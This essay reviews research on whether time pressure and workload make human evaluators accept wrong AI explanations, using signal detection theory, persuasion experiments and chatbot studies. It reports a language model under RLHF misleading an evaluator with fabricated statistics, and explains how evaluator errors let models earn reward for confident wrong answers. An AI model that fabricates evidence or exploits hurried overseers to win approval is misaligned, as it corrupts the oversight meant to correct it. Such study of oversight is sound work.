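# Time pressure, workload and the acceptance of wrong AI explanations by human evaluators

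## How acceptance of wrong explanations is measured, and what counts as load

A human evaluator decides whether to accept an AI system's output, such as a doctor looking at a suggested diagnosis, a programmer reviewing generated code, or a paid rater marking a chatbot's answers. Plans for the safe use of AI rely heavily on these evaluators. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call human oversight a "notorious centerpiece" of ethical guidelines and legislation. Evaluators often work quickly or have long queues, and the outputs they judge now tend to come with fluent written explanations. Do time pressure and heavy workloads make them accept more wrong outputs, and does a persuasive explanation add to the effect?

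In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), each evaluator had three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take an ordinary reader about a quarter of an hour to read. For one question, about open-access journals, the model argued for the wrong one of two answers, using fabricated statistics on the gain to the British and American economies, presented as quotations. The evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason. This case alone doesn't show whether the time limit caused the mistake. The evaluator might have accepted the same answer even with an hour to judge it, or with no argument attached.

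Mistakes like this matter beyond the single answer because developers train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two answers, and the records of these choices are called preference data. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will approve, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The procedure includes no separate check on whether an output is true. Wen and colleagues point out that weaknesses in the human ratings therefore pass into the reward model. If evaluators approve confident wrong answers, a model can earn reward by producing them. Collecting many thousands of judgements partly cancels out random errors, but not a bias that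 most evaluators share. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that developers still commonly train language models on human feedback, so evaluators' mistakes can still affect models in this way.

### Kinds of load

Load is any demand that leaves an evaluator less attention per judgement. It can come from a time limit on each judgement (time pressure), the number of judgements in a session or a day (review volume), a second task or a complex case.

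There are reasons to expect a time limit, a second task and a complex case to affect evaluators differently, though most are arguments from how the tasks work. A time limit cuts short the search for evidence. An evaluator who would have found the contradicting paragraph in minute six has to stop in minute three and decide mainly from the explanation. A second task occupies working memory without reducing the time available, so the evaluator can reread the passage but has trouble holding a claim in mind while doing it. A complex case has more to check, and extra time helps only an evaluator with the skill to use it.

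A long queue is odder, because no single judgement in it need be hurried. After two hundred sound outputs an evaluator has learned that checking rarely pays, and may be tired as well. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and stop to ask permission along the way. The users approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. (Theirs is a position paper. It draws evidence together and does not measure how often people approve a wrong action.)

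*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, reviews earlier work on time pressure and reports mixed findings. In some studies people depended more on automation under time constraints, and in others they depended on it less. One plausible reason for the decrease is that using advice also takes time, so a person in a hurry may skip it.

Load in this sense is something an employer or experimenter imposes, which is different from the strain people feel. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice on online listings, measures strain by asking participants afterwards about mental demand, effort and frustration. Such ratings can confirm that a time limit had some effect, but they cannot replace an assigned limit, since people may also feel strained because the advice confused them.

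### Two ways of accepting more wrong outputs

The central measure is the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong AI outputs or recommendations that evaluators accept. Some papers call it overreliance or the false positive rate, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* calls it "detrimental adherence". Many experiments report other measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. Thirteen reported overreliance as such, sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement alone doesn't show how often people accept wrong advice, because a person who agrees with the AI nine times in ten may be agreeing with nine right answers.

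Even the wrong-acceptance rate is ambiguous, because it can rise when evaluators become readier to accept anything or when they become worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory assumes that every output gives the evaluator some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs give a better impression on average than wrong ones, but their distributions overlap. The evaluator accepts any output whose impression is above a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, and acceptance bias depends on where the threshold is.

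Let H be the share of right outputs that the evaluator accepts and F the share of wrong ones, so that F is the wrong-acceptance rate. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(30%) is −0.524. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d' of zero means the evaluator cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A negative c means the evaluator leans towards accepting outputs, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

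An invented example shows why the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs are both needed. Evaluators A and B each accept 95% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones when they have plenty of time, and then both have to hurry.

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Hurried evaluator A | 97% | 45% | 2.01 | −0.88 |
| Hurried evaluator B | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 |

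Hurry raised the wrong-acceptance rate by 15 points for both A and B. A still tells right from wrong nearly as well as before but has lowered the threshold for accepting an explanation. This is deference, because A more readily adopts the AI's answer in place of an independent judgement. B's discrimination has fallen by more than half, and B leans, if anything, towards accepting less than before, so the rise in B's wrong acceptances is not due to deference.

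The distinction affects which remedy will work. A warning that some outputs are wrong might bring A's threshold back up. The same warning would mostly make B reject more right outputs, because B has trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones. B needs more time or better access to the evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a similar problem among quality-control inspectors, who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in bias, and the remedies that employers adopted on that basis would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity.

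Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either problem when most outputs are right. If nine outputs in ten are right, the unhurried evaluator judges 92.5% of all outputs correctly and A, who is hurried, judges 92.8% correctly. A scores slightly higher despite accepting 50% more wrong outputs.

Real evaluators sometimes lean towards rejecting AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's own first judgement, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, meaning weak discrimination and a marked leaning towards rejection. The analysis did not vary load. Most of the advice came without reasons,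 but sixteen further conditions included explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in d' or c in those. The leaning towards rejection is probably due partly to the procedure, because people who have already committed to an answer tend to stick to it, whereas an evaluator who sees the AI's answer first has no earlier answer to defend.

Comparing values of c across papers requires checking what each paper counts as a hit. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme, and varied the help they got but not their load. A bare AI recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, while d' and overall accuracy showed no reliable difference. A hit in this experiment is detecting a theme, so the lower c reflects a greater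 tendency to say the theme is present, whatever the AI recommended. It therefore doesn't show growing deference to the AI or give the rate at which people accepted its wrong advice.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d' is unaffected by response bias only if both distributions of impressions are normal and equally wide. Otherwise, d' changes when the threshold moves. Testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no judgements. A's small drop in d' from 2.17 to 2.01 could be an artefact of a shifted threshold, but B's drop to 0.97 is hard to explain that way.

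An RLHF evaluator who compares two answers has to pick one, so a general tendency to accept answers favours neither. The comparison can still go wrong if the evaluator can't tell which answer is better or favours the more persuasive one. Evidence that hurried people say yes more often therefore applies directly to approving a single output, but only indirectly to preference data.

### Automation bias and weight of advice

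Much of the older evidence on accepting wrong advice concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as approving a chatbot's false answer. It also covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, such as overlooking a bug because an automated reviewer raised no alarm. Only commission errors count towards the wrong-acceptance rate as defined above, since an omission involves no recommendation to accept.

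Some researchers use a stricter test, counting only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the wrong advice. This leaves out people who would have been wrong even without the AI. The test requires a first judgement made without the AI, which 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collect. Rosbach and colleagues count such switches as a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the advice was right, so their percentage has to be lower than the wrong-acceptance rate for the same data. Comparing the two would make their pathologists look more careful than they were.

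When the answer is a number, accepting becomes a matter of degree, and the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues report that across earlier studies people typically moved about 30% of the way towards the advice, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way.

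The weight of advice is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, small changes produce extreme values. For example, a person who starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 62 scores 2. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which can distort the average. A high weight is not necessarily a fault, because moving towards good advice is sensible. The measure can therefore show acceptance of wrong advice only when researchers calculate it separately for advice that was wrong.

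### Varying load, correctness and persuasiveness separately

A full answer requires an experiment that varies evaluator load, output correctness and explanation persuasiveness independently. With two levels of each, there are eight combinations. The experimenter prepares a right and a wrong answer to every question, writes a plain and a persuasive explanation for each answer, and assigns them at random to evaluators who have either ample time or a strict limit. Adding a third explanation level, a recommendation without reasons, shows whether giving reasons matters at all. The experimenter can then calculate H and F, and from them d' and c, for each pairing of load and explanation level.

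Whether persuasion adds to the effect of hurry is a question about a difference between differences:

(F hurried − F unhurried, persuasive) − (F hurried − F unhurried, plain)

A positive result means that time pressure increases acceptance of wrong explanations more when the explanation is persuasive. The result can depend on the scale. A rise from 30% to 45% and a rise from 70% to 85% are both 15 points, but on the z scale they are 0.40 and 0.51, so an interaction that is absent in percentage points can appear in c.

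Leaving out any of the three factors limits what an experiment can show. If every output is wrong, there is no H, and evaluators A and B from the example look identical. If every evaluator works to the same time limit, as in the three-minute task of Wen and colleagues, the experiment gives a wrong-acceptance rate under time pressure but doesn't show how much the pressure contributed. If the explanation never changes, the experiment can show how load affects the acceptance of advice, but not whether an argument would have made things worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* has this last limitation. It had 120 medical students prescribe with correct, incorrect or no automated advice in simple, interrupted and complex cases, and it counted omission and commission errors separately, but it did not vary persuasiveness.

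In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation but not the load. Their 320 participants made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, after seeing a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. It came either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Final accuracy was about the same in all conditions. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the extremely persuasive version brought no further increase, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. Explanations seem to have raised acceptance without helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and may have made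 them worse at it. Participants could take as long as they liked, so the experiment cannot show whether a time limit would have enlarged the effect.

In the study by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o made the errors itself, in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, rather than the researchers assigning them. The cases a model gets wrong often mislead people too. Berger and colleagues found that people who had not seen the AI's advice tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Some apparent acceptance of wrong predictions may therefore come from a person and a model being misled independently by the same case.

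Persuasive explanations can also increase load, because they are often longer and so take more time to read. Marusich and colleagues kept the average word counts of their explanations close and started the response timer only once the text had fully appeared. If a countdown runs from the start and the persuasive explanations are longer, evaluators have less time to check them.

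## Persuasion experiments that distract or hurry the listener

Long before language models existed, social psychologists ran experiments that varied both the listener's load and the quality of the argument. They already knew that distraction often makes people easier to persuade, and they had two explanations. One was that a distracted listener can't think of counterarguments. The other was that following a message through a distraction takes effort, which people justify to themselves by agreeing with what they heard. The second explanation predicts that distraction makes any message more persuasive, even a well-argued one, while the first predicts this only for messages that people would have turned against if they had thought about them.

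Petty, Wells and Brock tested this in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The experimenters varied how often the X appeared and whether the arguments were strong or weak. Distraction increased agreement with the weak arguments and reduced agreement with the strong ones, as the counterargument explanation predicts. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the 1976 data, shows that mildly distracted students agreed with a proposed tuition cut when the arguments were strong and disagreed when they were weak. For highly distracted students, the strength of the arguments made no difference.

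This experiment varied both load and persuasiveness, which few studies of AI advice do. However, it has no wrong-acceptance rate, because whether tuition should fall is a matter of opinion and the students rated how far they agreed. It also used a second task rather than a time limit. The two may be related, since psychologists later found that the effect of distraction disappeared when participants had more time to think about the message.

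### What the elaboration likelihood model predicts

Petty and Cacioppo built the elaboration likelihood model on results like these. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this take the central route and base their opinion on how good the arguments seem. Others take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert or how many arguments there are. Chaiken (1980) similarly distinguished systematic from heuristic processing, and pointed out that a cue can lead someone to accept a conclusion without accepting, or even taking in, the argument for it.

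The model predicts that hurried evaluators will accept more wrong explanations only when an unhurried evaluator would see through them. In these experiments, a "strong" argument is one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people with attention to spare, whether or not it is true. A made-up statistic that the evaluator can't check is strong in this sense, and load should make it less persuasive if anything, because the evaluator takes in less of it. If the source text contradicts the statistic in its sixth paragraph, the argument is weak only for evaluators who would read that far.

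Language models write confident, well-organised prose whether or not they are right, so an evaluator who falls back on fluency as a cue becomes more likely to accept any output. Load may therefore reduce discrimination, because the quality of the argument matters less, and increase acceptance bias if the remaining cues favour acceptance. Whether persuasive writing makes hurry more harmful depends on how it persuades, because load should increase the influence of a confident tone and reduce that of a clever but subtle argument.

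### Does understanding begin as belief?

According to the elaboration likelihood model, people form beliefs after some thought, however shallow. A more radical view is that people believe a statement as they understand it, and can only reject it afterwards, with effort. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) took this idea from Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that the mind first holds an idea neutrally and then judges it true or false.

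They use the comparison of a library that holds little fiction. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on everything else, so an untagged book is clearly one that nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the novels, which saves a lot of work, but a novel that hasn't been tagged yet looks like nonfiction. Outsiders can't tell the two systems apart if the librarians finish their work. The difference shows when the librarians are interrupted, which is why the experiments needed to put participants under load.

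In the first experiment, 35 students learned what they thought were Hopi words from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most sentences, the screen showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone interrupted the students three-quarters of a second later, and they had to press a button as fast as possible. In a later test, students correctly identified 55% of the true sentences and 55% of the false ones when they had not been interrupted. Interruption made little difference for true sentences (58%) but lowered the figure for false ones to 35%. The share of false sentences that students called true, the closest measure here to a wrong-acceptance rate, rose from 21% to 33%. That rise fell just short of statistical significance (p = .067), and each student had seen only two interrupted false sentences.

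The second experiment used video clips of smiling men, some of whom were supposedly faking happiness. Interruption lowered correct identification of the false smiles from 65% to 35%, while the figure for genuine smiles went from 60% to 65%. It didn't matter whether the students learned that a smile was false before or after they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that warning people in advance doesn't let them start out sceptical. But the analysis included only 18 students, so finding no difference is weak evidence for that conclusion.

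They also argued that interruption had not just made people readier to say "true", since it hadn't significantly raised acceptance of true items. Signal detection theory makes this less convincing. The students had only two answers to choose from, so if they answered for every face, interruption raised the share of false smiles they accepted from 35% to 65%, and the share of genuine ones from 60% to 65%. Their ability to tell the smiles apart (d') therefore fell from about 0.64 to zero, and their response bias (c) moved from about +0.07 to −0.39, which means they leaned towards accepting. If they had lost their discrimination but stayed neutral, they would have accepted about half of each kind. Acceptance of genuine smiles held steady because the loss of discrimination lowered it while the bias towards accepting raised it.

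The first experiment provided better evidence against guessing. When students saw sentences that had never appeared before, they called 8% of them false and only 3% true. People who say "true" whenever they are lost would be expected to call more of them true than false. The students also did not hesitate more over sentences that the tone had interrupted. But people may guess differently about a sentence they have half processed than about one they have never seen.

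The third experiment is perhaps the most worrying for people who skim an explanation before checking it. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, until they knew them well. They then speed-read some false sentences, for instance that glarks have brown fur when the students had learned that it is white. When asked about ten seconds later whether the same sentence was true, they were more likely to say yes than if they had not read it beforehand.

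Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested judgements about people. Participants read about a criminal defendant, and the text marked some of the statements as false. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers crawling across the screen. Participants then recommended a prison sentence, and Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, reports the averages. Undistracted readers chose 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 when they excused it. Distracted readers chose 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it sound worse. A further experiment replaced the digit task with time pressure, and false information about a college student then affected how much readers liked the student.

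All of these experiments varied load, but they presented the false statements without supporting reasons. The experimenters also told participants which statements were false, whereas an evaluator of AI outputs has to find that out. The experiments therefore measure how easily people forget a correction they have already received, which is only part of an evaluator's problem.

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) disputed the belief-by-default account in *Believe It or Not*, arguing that the sentences used to test it were uninformative when false. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing, so there is little to remember except the original sentence. By contrast, learning that someone does not own a television suggests quite a lot about them. When Hasson and colleagues used statements that were informative when false, interruption no longer led people to take them for true.

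In *Spinoza's Error*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) presented trivia from sources that were always right, always wrong, or right half the time. People who knew in advance how reliable each source was remembered truth and falsity equally well, as expected if the mind tags true statements as well as false ones. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found in a 2019 follow-up that cognitive load also impaired memory for "true" feedback, which is hard to explain if true statements never need a tag.

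Street and Kingstone (2017), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, let participants say they were unsure, and the leaning towards belief disappeared. On their account, distracted people are undecided, and when they have to choose, they make an informed guess from context. They usually guess "true" because most of what people hear is true. Mandelbaum (2014), by contrast, defends the Spinozan view, arguing that we generally believe what people say even when we know it to be false.

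The evidence supports a narrower claim than Gilbert's. Load can make people worse at using the information that a statement is false, and when they must give an answer anyway, they often accept the statement. Neither finding requires belief to be automatic. If Street and Kingstone are right, an "unsure" button would prevent some wrong acceptances by hurried evaluators, but if Gilbert is right, it would do little, because those evaluators wouldn't feel unsure.

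### News headlines against the clock

Experiments on false news come closer to the evaluator's task, because participants have to work out for themselves what is false. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked people to judge headlines within seven seconds while doing a second task that taxed their memory. The same people could then revise their answers with no time limit and no second task. Another group answered only once, without either constraint. People believed false headlines more in their first answers than in their revised ones, and more than the unconstrained group did. Belief in true headlines showed no such difference. Because the deadline and the second task were imposed together, the experiment can't show which of them increased belief in false headlines.

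Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, varied only the time limit. They had 760 Americans judge 16 true and 16 false headlines, either within six seconds or with no time limit. The limit was mild, since people in a pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds without one. Accuracy fell from 72.7% without the limit to 69.6% with it. In the statistical model, the score for telling true headlines from false ones dropped from 1.44 to 1.17, while people's overall leaning towards answering "false" hardly changed.

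The model's coefficients also allow a rough estimate of the wrong-acceptance rate. For headlines that were new to them, typical participants accepted about 13% of the false ones without a time limit and 18% with one, while their acceptance of true ones fell from about 63% to 60%. The invented evaluator B showed a larger change of the same kind, with wrong acceptances rising because of poorer discrimination rather than deference.

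Participants were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, but a time limit slightly weakened this tendency. That result doesn't fit the idea that hurried people rely more on surface cues. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, likewise found that the truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have encountered before, does not increase under time pressure. Familiarity isn't the same cue as a confident or fluent explanation, but psychologists often attribute its effect to how easily people process familiar material. So there is some reason to doubt that fluency influences people much more when they hurry. Sultan and colleagues suggest that a time limit may itself make reading feel harder.

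*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) describes an experiment in which 110 students received three news items a day on their phones for two weeks, shortly after a news outlet had published them. Each item was the original, a paraphrase by GPT-4, or a version to which GPT-4 had added something false. About half the items disappeared after seven seconds, though students could take as long as they wanted to rate them. The time limit raised ratings of false items by 0.22 points on a five-point accuracy scale and made no reliable difference to ratings of true ones. This effect is modest, given that true items scored about a point higher than false ones overall.

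Hurry may not be the only cause of the effect, either. With the time limit, students had to rely on memory, whereas without it the item stayed on the screen next to the questions and they could reread it while deciding. Many reviewing tools keep the output in view, so the effect of a seven-second glance might be smaller in those tools.

In all three headline experiments, load made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Sultan and colleagues found that people under pressure doubted true headlines more, but the other two experiments showed no reliable increase. None of the three varied how persuasive the headlines were, and a headline gives hardly any reasons for believing it.

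### AI persuaders

Experiments on AI persuasion use elaborate arguments but rarely vary the load on the people who read them. Most test whether models persuade better than humans do. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found practically no overall difference in earlier studies (a standardised effect of 0.02), although results depended a good deal on the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. Two other papers, both with live conversations, found an advantage for some models and are more informative about wrong answers.

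In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while chatting with a partner who tried to influence their answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a human who earned a bonus for succeeding. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that the partner's advice might not be helpful.

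They followed Claude to the wrong answer 45.7% of the time and the humans 35.4% of the time. These are wrong-acceptance rates, but persuasion doesn't account for all of them, since people who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong anyway. Against that baseline, Claude's false arguments cost about 15 percentage points of accuracy and the humans' about 8. Because the experiment also has rates for right answers, it is possible to work out roughly what changed:

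| Persuader | Followed to right answer (H) | Followed to wrong answer (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |

Group averages give only approximate values, but the pattern is fairly clear. Quiz takers could tell Claude's right answers from its wrong ones nearly as well as they could the humans', but they were more willing to go along with Claude. This difference is mostly deference, whereas the time limit on headlines mostly made people worse at telling true from false. If both results carried over to evaluators, hurry and persuasion would raise wrong acceptances in different ways, and their effects might well add up, though no experiment here tested them together.

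Liu and colleagues did not vary load. The chats were short for everyone, and the instructions to Claude described the time as "extremely limited". Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 from a human, so its partners also had more to read. In an exploratory analysis of five message features together, only the use of extreme terms such as "completely" and "definitely" explained a statistically reliable part of Claude's advantage. The estimate for the number of words was larger, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 found a smaller gap on wrong answers, 34.7% against 28.2% for humans, but the human figure came from the first experiment and covered only the question types used in both.

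Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. Compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its right answers showed no clear decline. People who had stayed confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it became less compliant afterwards. They seem to have learned that their partner was unreliable. About half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, which gave them far more chances to learn this than an evaluator has when the AI is right nineteen times in twenty.

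*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the work most relevant to load. It reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first, models including Claude Opus 4.1 argued for positions on British policy and moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in less than a second.

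Hackenburg and colleagues then held the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the debaters, who had by then received coaching, fell from 4.1 points to nothing. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also didn't notice much of the inaccuracy, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

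The slower AI could have been less persuasive because it gave people less to read, more time to think, or fewer reasons to change their minds. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it doesn't establish that listeners gave in because they couldn't keep up. Participants also had no time limit for reading, and because the experiment measured political opinions, it can't show how often people accept wrong answers.

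A follow-up survey five to ten months later partly tests whether the AI had merely overwhelmed people. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions that people form without much thought should fade faster. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had, which counts somewhat against that explanation, but the comparison is rough because so little of either effect remained.

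## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot and a thirty-second limit

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot that explained its answers. In one experiment, they allowed some participants only thirty seconds per question. None of the headline or AI persuasion experiments tested a time limit on people reading an explanation.

Shaw and Nave used seven reworded items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each item has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Participants could consult the chatbot, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, as often as they liked, or ignore it. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at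 random, and a short rationale for it.

Study 1 had 359 participants and no time limit. Those without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

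The 80% wrong-acceptance rate overstates the chatbot's harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points across all the questions where it was set to be wrong, including those where people never asked it. Assuming the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, opening it lowered accuracy by about 27 points. In most of the other cases where people accepted its wrong answer, they would probably have got the question wrong without it.

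Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", and they count every case of following wrong advice as surrender. But an answer doesn't show how much thought went into it. Some participants may have checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing, since these questions are designed to make the wrong answer look right.

### The thirty-second limit

Shaw and Nave expected a time limit to make people rely more on the chatbot. In Study 2, they randomly assigned 228 people to a thirty-second countdown on each question and 257 to no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which was included to measure how well they did alone. In the table, "frequent users" opened the chat at least twice.

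| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, if they opened it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed right advice, if they opened it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Under the limit, acceptance of wrong advice fell by about two percentage points and acceptance of right advice by about thirteen. These rates imply that d' fell from 0.19 to −0.14, meaning that people could barely tell right advice from wrong with unlimited time and couldn't do it at all with the limit. They also imply that c rose from −0.76 to −0.52, meaning that people leaned less towards accepting advice under the limit.

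That apparent loss of discrimination could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave tested whether the time limit changed the gap between following right and wrong advice, and the result was not significant (p = 0.102). The confidence interval was wide, ranging from a two-thirds fall to a one-tenth rise in the odds of following right advice relative to wrong advice. The experiment therefore gives no reliable evidence that time pressure made people less selective, but it can't rule out a substantial effect.

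### Why accuracy fell without more deference

Under the time limit, frequent users' accuracy on the questions with wrong advice fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. This could have happened even if they were just as willing to reject the chatbot's answer, because they also had to find the correct one in less time. The limit clearly made the puzzles harder, since people's accuracy without the chatbot fell by 14 points.

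Shaw and Nave also pooled their three experiments to examine cases in which people opened the chat and it gave wrong advice. Under the time limit, people rejected the advice and answered correctly in 6.2% of these cases, rejected it but still answered wrongly in 13.8%, and followed it in the remaining 80.0%. Without the limit, the figures were about 18%, 6% and 76%, based on the rounded changes in the paper. So people who rejected the wrong advice found the right answer about three times in four without the limit, but less than one time in three with it.

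In the pooled data, the thirty-second limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without the chatbot, 13.5 points when the chatbot was right and 11.3 points when it was wrong. These similar losses suggest that the limit made it harder to reach a correct answer in time, whatever the chatbot answered. If the limit had mainly made people rely on the chatbot, accuracy should have fallen most when the chatbot was wrong and least when it was right.

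Time pressure raised the share of people following the wrong advice by only about 4 points, although popular retellings say it made people surrender more to the AI. They may have taken this from the pooled analysis, where Shaw and Nave write that time pressure "increased cognitive surrender", with an odds ratio of 3.19 (p = 0.044). That analysis compares following the wrong advice with rejecting it and answering correctly, and leaves out people who rejected the advice but still got the question wrong. Correct rejections fell by about 12 points, which roughly tripled the odds. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so even this change is very uncertain.

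The two analyses also give different figures for how often people followed wrong advice under the time limit. Only Study 2 had a limit, and its own figure is 72.3%, while the other analysis gives 80.0%. The main text doesn't explain the difference. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from Shaw and Nave's business school, describes the other two experiments but omits the time limit.

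### Limits of the experiment

Shaw and Nave counted a question as wrong if time ran out. A person who consulted the chatbot had thirty seconds to type a message, wait for the reply, read it and enter an answer. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from blank answers rather than bad judgement.

Blank answers could also hide a rise in deference. Suppose 10% of the cases in which hurried people opened the chat ended with no answer, and these counted as not following the advice. When people did answer, they would have followed wrong advice 80% of the time, up from 74.6% without the limit, and right advice 75% of the time, down from 80.3%. The 10% is invented, but the example shows that a flat rate of accepting wrong advice doesn't prove that deference stayed the same.

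Another problem is that participants chose whether to open the chat, and those who trusted AI more used it more. The time limit may have affected who opened the chat twice and so counted as a frequent user, so the frequent users in the two groups may have been different kinds of people. Evaluators of AI outputs usually can't choose whether to look at the output, because they have to judge it.

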